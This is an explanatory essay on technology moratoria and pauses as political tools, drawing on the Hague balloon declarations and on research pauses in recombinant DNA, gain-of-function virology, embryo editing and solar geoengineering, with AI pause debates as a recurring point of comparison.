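# Moratoria and slowdowns of technology as political tools

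## What is a technology moratorium, and what is it for?

A technology moratorium is a declared stop to a technical activity, such as a kind of experiment, the testing of a weapon, the planting of a crop or the training of an AI model. It lasts for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Governments impose moratoria through laws and treaties or by withholding research money, and scientists and companies sometimes adopt them voluntarily. The word goes back to Roman law, under which an emperor could grant debtors a delay of payment. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, place the moratorium between consent and prohibition, because when it ends the activity may resume, resume under new limits, or be permanently banned.

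A *pause* is another word for a moratorium, common in debates about research and AI. A *ban* has no planned end. A *phase-out* is a ban introduced in steps, usually on something already in wide use. For example, a government might set closing dates for its existing power stations instead of shutting them overnight. In a *slowdown*, or *pacing*, developers continue their work but deliberately go more slowly than they could.

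People use words like "moratorium" and "ban" loosely, sometimes for a reason. The ETC Group, which campaigns against climate engineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to offset warming), has used both words for the same demand. In 1999, twelve European Union member states, enough to block any decision, announced that they would hold up new authorisations of genetically modified crops. Most observers called this a moratorium, but the EU told the World Trade Organization that there had never been one and that it was only taking the time a prudent government would take.

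### The choices that any moratorium must settle

Whoever drafts a moratorium has to decide what it covers, whom it binds, how long it lasts, what ends it and who checks.

Many of the problems with moratoria come from their scope. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering. All of them would have stopped full-scale deployment, but the strictest would also have stopped even the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few were vague enough to cover computer modelling. A moratorium that is too broad stops useful, low-risk work, while one that is too narrow fails to cover new techniques, as happened with several laws on human cloning.

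A moratorium can bind the people who adopt it or someone else, and enforcement depends on which. Scientists who agree among themselves to stop have little beyond peer pressure to enforce the agreement, whereas a government can withdraw funding or prosecute.

A moratorium can end on a set date, after an outside event or by a vote. Herzog and Parson give the examples of ten years, a rise of more than 2.5 degrees in global temperature, and a majority decision at an annual meeting. The type of ending affects who has to persuade others. If the moratorium has an end date, the people who want to extend it must win a new agreement before it expires. If it lasts until a condition is met, such as "until we understand the risks", the people who want to restart must persuade everyone else that the condition holds. If nobody can ever meet the condition, the moratorium is effectively a ban.

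A moratorium also raises the problem of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia and the Netherlands proposed that armies freeze the design of their rifles for five years. The other great powers refused, giving the technical reason that no army could prove it had left its rifles unimproved without revealing its secrets to the others.

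### Three purposes

Which of these settings make sense depends on the moratorium's purpose. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria since about the mid-twentieth century, seven from diplomacy and five from contested science. Earlier studies had compared at most two. They sorted the twelve by purpose into risk-management, principled-conflict and bargaining moratoria. Seven fit a single type, and the other five are mixtures.

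A risk-management moratorium pauses an activity so that people have time to study its dangers and build controls against them. Its backers believe that the activity could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm, that nobody yet has the risk under control, and that continuing makes matters worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. A laboratory that stops alone achieves little, so laboratories have to stop together.

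The case for stopping early draws on a dilemma described by the historian of science David Collingridge and discussed in Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*. While a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, it has established companies and users that can block control. A moratorium is meant to keep the technology in its early stage until regulators know more. Parson does not accept the dilemma in its starkest form, since industrial democracies have managed many new technologies tolerably well, often because the harm came through pollutants or energy flows that regulators already understood. The argument for a pause is therefore weaker when a new technology causes harm in familiar ways.

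A moratorium of this type succeeds only if it stops the dangerous work while still allowing research into the danger, and if its conditions for restarting are strict enough for outsiders to trust. The 1970s pause on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms, met both requirements because biologists could work out containment rules without running the riskiest experiments. Climate engineering is harder because small trials only partly show what large ones would do, so at some point the research itself becomes dangerous. The people who do the work may support a pause because they are truly concerned, or because outsiders are increasingly alarmed and a voluntary pause helps them keep control of the rules. In 1998, medical and industry groups cited voluntary moratoria on human cloning when they fought and defeated a restrictive bill in the US Senate.

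Some opponents believe the activity is wrong in itself, so they are not asking for better controls. They would prefer a ban but lack the support for one, so they accept a principled-conflict moratorium as a partial victory, which also attracts people who only worry about risks. The moratorium changes the status quo, so the other side now has to win a decision to restart. It also gives opponents a success to rally around and time in which opinion may move further their way. The two sides judge success differently, since one's gain is the other's loss, though both can benefit if the stop calms a violent dispute or if science finds a way around the objection. Herzog and Parson expect that insiders will never support such a moratorium and that a government or other outside authority must impose it. Evidence may count for little once principle is involved. In whaling, a mixed case, scientists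 advising the whaling regime have repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risk of extinction, and opponents have responded by disputing the scientists' methods.

A bargaining moratorium is for parties who already know their interests and want a deal. It suspends acts that tempt each party but would wreck the talks, such as seizing a disputed resource during negotiations, or it postpones a question too divisive to settle yet. Only the bargaining parties join. The terms must be fair enough that all of them will comply, and the moratorium must last until the talks end. The Antarctic Treaty is a clear example. It left seven countries' claims unchanged but provided that nothing done under the treaty could create or strengthen a claim, so states no longer had a reason to build bases to support claims of sovereignty. Pauses in nuclear testing during negotiations are another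 example.

In all three, the dispute is settled mostly through research, campaigning or negotiation during the moratorium, rather than by the moratorium itself. Herzog and Parson studied only moratoria that took effect, so their cases cannot show how often calls for a moratorium fail, or what a failed call achieves.

### Slowing rivals, protecting producers, setting the agenda

A call for a moratorium can achieve quite a lot even if it fails, because a demand to stop is short, it can be answered yes or no, and officials have to explain why they want to continue. Herzog and Parson make a similar point in their conclusions, suggesting that an early moratorium on large-scale climate engineering would draw more attention to the subject and get governments talking, even though nobody was proposing such projects at the time.

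States can also use restraint to hold back a competitor. In 1899 Britain and Germany, which had strong fleets, were willing to give up submarine torpedo boats if every other state did the same. France, the Netherlands and others refused to lose a cheap defence against those fleets. Britain tried again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, calling the submarine an illegitimate weapon, and France led the resistance. The British argument about drowned civilians was a serious one after the First World War, but a ban would also have benefited Britain, which had the largest navy in the world. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad, can slow a rival without its agreement.

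Established producers sometimes need protection from a new technology, and a moratorium provides it. Herzog and Parson describe how some farmers in the European dispute over genetically modified crops had an economic interest in keeping the crops out and sided with people who had environmental and moral objections. Large agricultural firms and exporting countries had an equally clear interest in approval. Several scientific reviews have found that these crops carry risks similar to those of conventional crops, but risk assessment was never likely to break up a coalition that also had economic and moral reasons to oppose them.

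### The balloon declarations of 1899 and 1907

The Hague conferences are a small example of states trying to limit weapons technology. *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)* (Baker, 2009) reports that Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the leaders of 59 states to the first conference. Russia hoped to halt the growth of armaments, but proposals to limit the powders, explosives and guns that armies relied on all failed. The full conference approved a ban on dropping explosives from balloons without debating it.

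Russia had wanted a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons, but the conference limited it to five years. The American military delegate, Captain William Crozier, had objected to permanently banning a weapon the delegates had no experience of. He argued that a balloon that couldn't be steered would scatter its bombs and hurt bystanders without serving any military purpose, but a steerable one might hit the targets that mattered and so limit destruction elsewhere.

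*Declaration (IV,1)* of 29 July 1899, whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes, banned the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a ...", which included aeroplanes. It restricted only their use, so states could still build and test whatever they liked. It bound the parties only in wars among themselves and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. A party could leave on a year's notice. The agreement had no inspectorate and hardly needed one, because a state cannot bomb an enemy in secret. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia ratified it, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records, but Britain did not join. The ban ran from September 1900 to September 1905.

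The balloon ban only partly fits the risk-management and bargaining types. Like a risk-management moratorium, it addressed a new danger, had a fixed term and used humanitarian language, but the conference set up no inquiry into bombing and drafted no rules to follow the ban when it expired. The fact that states bound one another suggests a bargaining moratorium, but that type is useful because it suspends acts that tempt the parties, and bombing from free balloons tempted hardly anyone. When Austria tried it against Venice in 1849, the wind carried balloons back over the Austrian lines. The powers therefore gave up a nearly useless method of attack and kept the right to resume it once it became useful. Russia may have had a further motive, since an airship project in St Petersburg had failed while French and German work was advancing, although the delegates' speeches do not prove it.

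By the second conference, in 1907, steerable airships were entering military service. Belgium proposed renewing the declaration against dropping explosives from balloons. A press cable that August, preserved in the National Library of New Zealand's *Hague Peace Convention*, reported thirty powers in favour (Germany only if everyone agreed), five against, including France and Russia, and nine abstaining. The new declaration was to run until the close of a third peace conference, according to the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. The legal scholars Dietrich Schindler and Jiří Toman attribute the change to progress in flight in a note from *The Laws of Armed Conflicts*, reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*.

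The declaration could not restrain bombing in 1914 because France, Germany and Russia had not joined it, and one clause released every party once an outsider entered a war. Hansard (1912) records that a minister was still citing it in the House of Commons and promised that the next conference would meet in 1915. That conference never met, so the declaration never expired and is formally still in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists Ethiopia as joining on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy, which was not a party, invaded and bombed it. The 1907 delegates also made a more durable rule by extending the existing ban on attacking undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", so that it covered attacks from the air.

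### Leaders and followers

France and Germany led in airships by 1907, and that year they refused a restraint they had accepted in 1899. Britain moved in the opposite direction. Russia does not fit this pattern, because it also refused but had no such lead to protect. Still, a state's position in a technology race plainly affects how much it gives up by accepting restraint.

If a country that leads its rival by two years stops alone for one, and the rival keeps its old speed, the lead falls to about a year. A stop longer than two years puts the rival in front. In practice, a rival that relies on the leader's published results, exported machines or trained people will slow down when the leader does. The halted work may also move to another country, funder or company, which is known as displacement. And a lead is worth little if the technology turns out to be useless, or as dangerous to its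 owner as to anyone else.

Mutual restraint, in which each party stops on condition that the others do the same, avoids giving up a lead to rivals. Both sides may prefer a joint stop to a race, but each may do better still by continuing in secret while the other stops, and each fears that the other will do so. Verification eases that fear, as does having enough time to restart after discovering cheating, before losing anything important. The results of game-theory models of an AI pause depend on much the same conditions.

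The leader in a technology and its followers also want different terms from a moratorium. A freeze at present levels preserves the leader's advantage, and a limit on the followers' cheap substitute increases it. For this reason, the United States refused in 1856 to outlaw privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade. It had a small navy and would have lost its substitute for a large one, while the major naval powers kept their fleets.

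In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that many people are too pessimistic about both kinds of restraint. They reason that a developer that stops alone leaves the technology to less scrupulous ones, and that a joint stop requires negotiation, monitoring and enforcement around a technology that keeps advancing. Yet states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped weapons meant to spread radioactive dust. The full list of abandoned weapons is probably longer, because unbuilt weapons leave few traces.

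Maas's list of abandoned projects is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Maas concedes that some were dropped because they looked costly, redundant or unworkable, and that concern about risk, treaties or reputation seems to have decided only a few cases. A harder test is whether a state will forgo a weapon that it believes will work and that its rival is building. Maas also expects AI to be harder to restrain than many past technologies, partly because it earns money at intermediate stages and no single institution controls the field.

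### How a pause can affect an authoritarian government

An authoritarian government holds power without free elections and independent courts. A pause could affect such a government in at least four ways, and could help it in one way while hurting it in another.

The most familiar effect of a moratorium is on a democracy's power relative to other states. If a democracy stops developing a technology and an authoritarian rival continues, the rival gains in whatever the technology provides, such as weapons, industry or intelligence. The democracy can gain instead if the rival was ahead and must also stop. The rival's gain can also be smaller if its progress depended on the democracy's. If both sides stop and verification works, the balance of power may hardly change.

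A foreign government can also covertly take part in the public debate over a pause. The Soviet Union called such work active measures, which included forgeries, front organisations and secret funding. An authoritarian government might back a campaign to stop a technology in a rival country, or back the technology's defenders if that served it better. A movement can share a foreign government's aims for independent reasons, so a claim of influence needs evidence of money, direction or contact, and then evidence that these changed the result. People can also use an accusation of foreign influence to discredit domestic critics, whether or not it is true.

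Within a country, a technology may serve the police, the public or both. Stopping the spread of face-recognition cameras would take a tool away from rulers, but the public would lose one if a new means of private communication were stopped. Rulers who ban a technology to protect themselves may later lose economic growth or military strength as a result.

Enforcing a moratorium can give governments new powers to license, inspect, search, track equipment and punish. The balloon declaration required almost none of these. Stopping work that can be done unseen in a laboratory or a data centre requires far more, and an elected government that acquires such powers passes them on to whoever governs next. An authoritarian government may already have them, and a pause would give it a respectable reason to use them. How intrusive enforcement is depends on what the inspectors have to watch. Counting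 specialised chips as they leave a few factories intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone who writes software.

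## What happens when a field of research is paused?

Research pauses usually rely on peer pressure and the withdrawal of funding, which do not reach everyone who could do the experiments. Examples since the 1970s come from four fields: recombinant DNA, work that makes viruses more dangerous, heritable editing of the human genome, and solar geoengineering. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on AI cited the virus and genome cases as precedents.

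### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg had considered putting such hybrids into living bacteria, but gave up the idea after another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen made the technique far easier. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he found that some had not considered the hazards at all. Scientists at a conference that year voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risk, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

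In July 1974 Berg and ten co-signers, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in three leading journals. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. They could not enforce this, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied, including people who disagreed with the request. It probably helped that the signers promised a conference early in 1975, so researchers knew roughly how long they would wait.

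More than 140 people from 16 countries came to that conference, at the Asilomar centre in California, in February 1975. The organisers limited it to laboratory safety and excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses, although the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was growing in the same years. The scientists could not agree on what was dangerous until the last evening, when lawyers explained that researchers might be personally liable for an accident. Overnight the organisers wrote a proposal that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own containment requirements. Nearly everyone accepted it. Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who regretted signing the 1974 letter, voted against it.

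The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, adopted interim rules based on the proposal. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They bound anyone who took NIH money, and other laboratories followed them voluntarily.

Events between 1976 and 1978 support only part of a common account of Asilomar, in which the pause kept control with scientists and headed off legislation. Admirers often credit the pause with both results. Some critics accept much of this account but object that a group of experts wrote their own rules to avoid heavier ones.

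Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took the plan to public hearings in June 1976. The city council then voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The law passed on its advice largely made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, so the residents ended up adopting the scientists' rules. Other towns debated restrictions of their own.

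Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have given a national commission of eleven, most of them non-scientists, the power to license laboratories. Representative Richard Ottinger's proposal would have enforced the NIH guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000. None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and by February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill. NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and made them voluntary in 1981.

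The claim about legislation therefore holds for federal law but not for local law. Even at the federal level, it is hard to credit the pause with preventing legislation, because the pause had first drawn politicians' attention to the research. Most Americans first heard of the technique from the journalists who attended Asilomar, and Berg spent the next few years travelling to hearings to contain the reaction. Watson called the whole thing a tactical mistake, while David Baltimore, another signer, thought that things would have gone a lot worse without it. There is no way to test which of them was right, but workable rules and the absence of accidents surely made it easier for legislators to leave the matter alone.

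Control passed from scientists to a government funder that took their advice, and it has stayed there. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the old guidelines with a policy for all biohazards. The policy would apply to every project involving biohazards at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project.

Work moved when the rules differed from place to place, though apparently not during the seven months of the moratorium itself. Tom Maniatis, who was trying to clone genes at Harvard, left for California after the trouble in Cambridge. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert took its work on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military site, because the site had the high containment that American rules then required. Companies had more freedom than universities. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, did not have to follow the guidelines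 because it was a private firm.

### Viruses made more dangerous

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new traits or strengthens existing ones. Most of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Their defenders value them as a way to see which viruses might cause the next pandemic.

The moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research followed a dispute over two papers, in which teams in Wisconsin and Rotterdam described altered viruses that could pass between mammals. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended publishing the papers without the key details, a position they later reversed. In January 2012, while the dispute continued, 40 influenza researchers announced that they would stop research on how H5N1 spreads. FAS's *Science and Security* records that they came from the United States, China, Japan, several European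 countries and Canada, so the moratorium included most of the people able to do the work. They lifted it after a year. American laboratories had to wait longer because their government was still deciding which projects it would fund.

The government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories exposed staff to anthrax, shipped samples contaminated with bird flu and found forgotten smallpox. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they showed that good laboratories make mistakes. That October the Obama administration stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the Wisconsin team, said in NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that his laboratory would not start new projects and would consult NIH about the ones under way.

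The pause ended in 2017, when the health department introduced a review framework. Funding agencies sent a committee any proposal they thought might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but they still made the final decision. The framework seems to have stopped very little. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* finds no proposal that reviewers rejected outright. Two older projects resumed, and a third was approved with changes, but its money then went to other approaches.

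The American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was studying coronaviruses with NIH money and passed part of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project later became notorious, but officials did not count it as gain-of-function research under either the 2014 pause or the 2017 framework, so it continued throughout. This suggests that the scope of the rules was badly drawn. It is weaker evidence for the claim, which people sometimes make, that the American pause pushed dangerous research into China, because the project had not been stopped in the United States and so had no need to move.

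#### How the virologists lost

Until 2020 the defenders of this research were winning. Their work had funding and rarely failed review. Their opponents were mostly other scientists, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, and the two sides argued in journals and at workshops about the probability of a laboratory accident. At a 2015 workshop Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, dismissed Lipsitch's estimates as "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Hardly anyone outside these circles knew about the experiments.

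Covid-19 then affected the politics of gain-of-function research, even though nobody has established where the virus came from. Most scientists still think it probably passed to people from animals, while several US agencies favour a laboratory leak, with low or moderate confidence. Prominent scientists had dismissed the leak theory early in 2020, and when it became respectable a year later, they looked as though they had been protecting their field. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who had long defended gain-of-function work, conceded in August 2020 that their opponents had been right about how vulnerable the world was to a pandemic. By then, views on the origin of Covid were also becoming a sign of party loyalty.

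The New Atlantis blames the virologists' defeat on the way they had argued. They treated the amount of risk that society should bear as a technical matter and never made a case to the public, which was paying for the research and would suffer from an accident. This explains a good deal, but it cannot explain everything, because the biologists at Asilomar were nearly as insular and got most of what they wanted. Their field went on to produce hundreds of uneventful experiments and a new industry. The virologists' lack of supporters outside their field mattered little until there was a pandemic and they needed support for research whose benefits were difficult to point to.

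In 2024 the Biden administration issued a stricter policy on gain-of-function research, a compromise that had taken years to negotiate. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed that deadline.

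The order also suspended research. NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend other work that met the definition. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might be covered, then removed those they judged safe. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

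The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule meant to prevent pandemics. The American Society for Microbiology led a protest letter in July 2025, arguing that the suspended work already went through close review and that stopping it would delay treatments and diagnostics.

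The replacement policy, a ban on federal funding, finally appeared in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy text (United States Government, 2026) defines the prohibited research by a two-part test. The work must be likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might meet the test can still receive funding if a single government-wide review body concludes that it does not. Scientists must certify in writing whether their work is prohibited, and those who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

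The second part of the test leaves much to judgement. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for years, said the policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026) supports oversight but argues that the categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

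Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their guidance. The 2025 suspension, imposed pending new rules, continues until they have done so and the review body exists. By then it will have lasted more than a year and a half.

Privately funded work remains legal. According to the policy, stopping it would take new legislation, and for now institutions with federal grants must report any such work each year. Federal money can no longer go to life-science research in countries of concern, but those countries can still fund it themselves. It is too early to know whether any of the suspended projects will find other funders.

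### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this look practical after 2012. In March 2015, two groups of scientists responded within days of each other. Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and colleagues argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. Several of them worked on treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, and they feared that a scandal over embryos would damage that field too. The second group, which published in *Science*, included Berg and Baltimore, who had both been at Asilomar forty years earlier. This group discouraged any attempt to produce a child from edited cells but wanted laboratory research to continue.

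An international summit in Washington that December took the second position. Its organisers, who included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with pregnancies until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. They avoided the word "moratorium" and had no way to detect or punish anyone who ignored them. The US Congress went further that month and barred the drug regulator from considering any trial that would involve editing an embryo to start a pregnancy. The bar is part of an annual spending law and lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has kept renewing it, so the one-year restriction has become close to a ban.

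In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment, saying that the edits were imprecise, the consent process was poor and there are simpler ways to protect a child from HIV. He Jiankui had trained in the United States and had told several American scientists about the plan. Some objected privately, but none raised the alarm publicly, even though the norm against such experiments depended on peer pressure.

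Chinese rules dating from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui had done, but the penalties were weak. The authorities failed to notice the experiment while it was going on, then closed down the work within days of the announcement. In December 2019, after a closed trial, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for illegally practising medicine. An amendment to the criminal code, in force since March 2021, specifically prohibits implanting edited embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. China went from a guideline to a criminal offence in a little over two years after the announcement, faster than most democracies legislate on biology.

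In response to the births, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, several Chinese researchers and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed in *Nature* in March 2019 that nations declare a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could permit specific uses if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established broad agreement at home. They preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty. No global moratorium followed. The national academies and the World Health Organization set up expert committees instead, and some opponents of the proposal feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift.

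In May 2025 professional bodies for cell and gene therapy, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members sell or develop treatments for existing patients, so they had the same reason as Lanphier's group to distance their work from embryo editing. But the safety argument does not depend on that interest, because existing methods could still cause unintended changes that a child would carry for life.

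Companies entered the field that same year. Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive all said they hoped to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos, and Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, where the law might allow it. The company said it was doing only laboratory research and would not proceed unless the method proved safe. American scientists, who once had to worry mainly about an ambitious colleague, now also have to consider investors who can choose where the work is done.

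### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance with particles high in the atmosphere. Herzog and Parson describe such methods as very cheap and say some could cool the planet within about a year. These methods would not address other damage, such as ocean acidification. The low cost makes a moratorium harder to keep, because a determined group may not need government money.

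In October 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Nagoya, invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings. Campaigners usually call the decision a moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. The decision has no end date, and it makes the research that could provide that scientific basis more controversial.

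Herzog and Parson found that public funders were already reluctant and had avoided large commitments by 2016. They also found that the few small outdoor experiments had relied on private or unrestricted money, unclear regulations and some concealment of the experimenters' intentions. These experiments taught scientists little and mostly provoked calls for tighter restrictions.

Researchers at Harvard planned to release a small quantity of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved, and the university appointed an independent committee to advise on whether they should. The first flight, planned for 2021 in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop. The committee recommended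 a halt, and Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, had no such committee. In 2022 its founders launched balloons of sulphur dioxide in Baja California without asking the Mexican government, and the company later began selling "cooling credits". The amounts of gas were far too small to affect the climate. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and within weeks the company was launching balloons from Nevada.

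American states have since passed bans of their own. Tennessee prohibited the release of substances to alter weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face five years in prison. Some supporters of these laws had ordinary environmental worries, but many believed the unfounded theory that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme. The scope of the laws reflects that belief. Florida's also covers cloud seeding, an old and mostly local technique for producing rain.

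Larger sums have gone to other projects. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025 and hopes to sell the service to governments. In the same year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research, including some small outdoor trials with public consultation. Government-funded research therefore revived in a country that had taken part in the 2010 decision, while the American university that had submitted to outside advice gave up.

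### Where the work went, and who gained authority

Research most clearly moves elsewhere when only one place stops it. Gilbert's group flew to England, and Make Sunsets moved to another country. The voluntary moratoria of 1974 and 2012 held better because they included nearly everyone who could do the experiments, who all depended on the same few journals and on one another's good opinion. These moratoria were also short, and nobody has tested whether such an agreement could last ten years, or survive in a field where a company can do the work without publishing it.

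The money spent on embryo editing and solar geoengineering since 2022 suggests that pausing research in these fields would be difficult. Restraint by universities did not necessarily create the companies working in them, since CRISPR became easier to use and the climate grew warmer, and both would have attracted investors anyway. A pause more visibly affects who does the work. Careful institutions stop when somebody objects, which leaves the research to people who answer to fewer outsiders. This is a disadvantage of a pause that binds only careful institutions, and it is as much an argument for binding the others as for having no pause.

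Authority over the research moved upwards in most of these cases. Control of recombinant DNA work passed from individual laboratories to NIH, and control of virus research has passed from NIH's specialists to political appointees. Chinese courts and American legislators now set the limits on pregnancies from edited embryos. Nobody has comparable authority over solar geoengineering, and state legislatures are claiming it one at a time. Scientists kept the most influence over recombinant DNA, where they had acted before any politician asked them to and had a funder willing to turn their proposals into rules. They were also lucky that the danger proved smaller than they had feared. The influenza researchers also acted early, in 2012, but resumed work before there were rules that outsiders trusted.

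These cases show little sign that an American or European pause let an authoritarian government take over a field. Chinese scientists joined the 2012 moratorium, and China's government punished the country's most famous violator, whose experiment its existing rules had failed to prevent. After that experiment, the government did gain a new criminal law and a chance to present itself as a responsible power.

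## Who gains at home when a technology is held back?

Halting a commercial technology affects more people than pausing a field of research. Companies lose sales, their competitors may gain, and politicians have to defend the decision at elections. Several researchers have collected cases where governments or companies held a technology back anyway, mostly to find out whether AI could be held back too.

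Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, but says that many need much further investigation. The cases vary widely. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog includes an early Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled, French hovertrains that were abandoned because of officials' conflicts of interest, and the electric cars of the 1900s, which Maas says lost out partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Weak batteries explain the electric cars' failure at least as well.

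*Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists three cases that the group investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also gives a longer list of cases that the group considers plausible but did not investigate. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that restraint in the three investigated fields cost society very large sums. Cheaper electricity from nuclear power might have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year to some countries, and earlier Covid vaccines far more.

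Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, reviewed six fields to see whether protest had ever stopped a technology, spending two to four hours on most of them. Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of Europe's halt to genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30, and of Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb by 1 to 15. These are one person's judgements, and Harrison revised the definition behind them after a reader pointed out that an event that happened may not have been certain to happen.

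These lists, like the twelve moratoria that Herzog and Parson compared, cannot give a success rate, because the researchers set out to find cases of restraint. They also had to judge what caused the restraint, and many of the technologies had other drawbacks. Sweden's governing party thought a nuclear bomb would cost too much and might draw the country into a war. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, when it was in a position to sell substitutes.

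Korzekwa's main doubt about the AI Impacts cases is that nobody may have had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. A country might save thousands of lives by replacing coal with nuclear power, but the company building the reactor cannot charge for saving them. If the gains are spread across so many people, a government can forgo large benefits without facing a powerful opponent.

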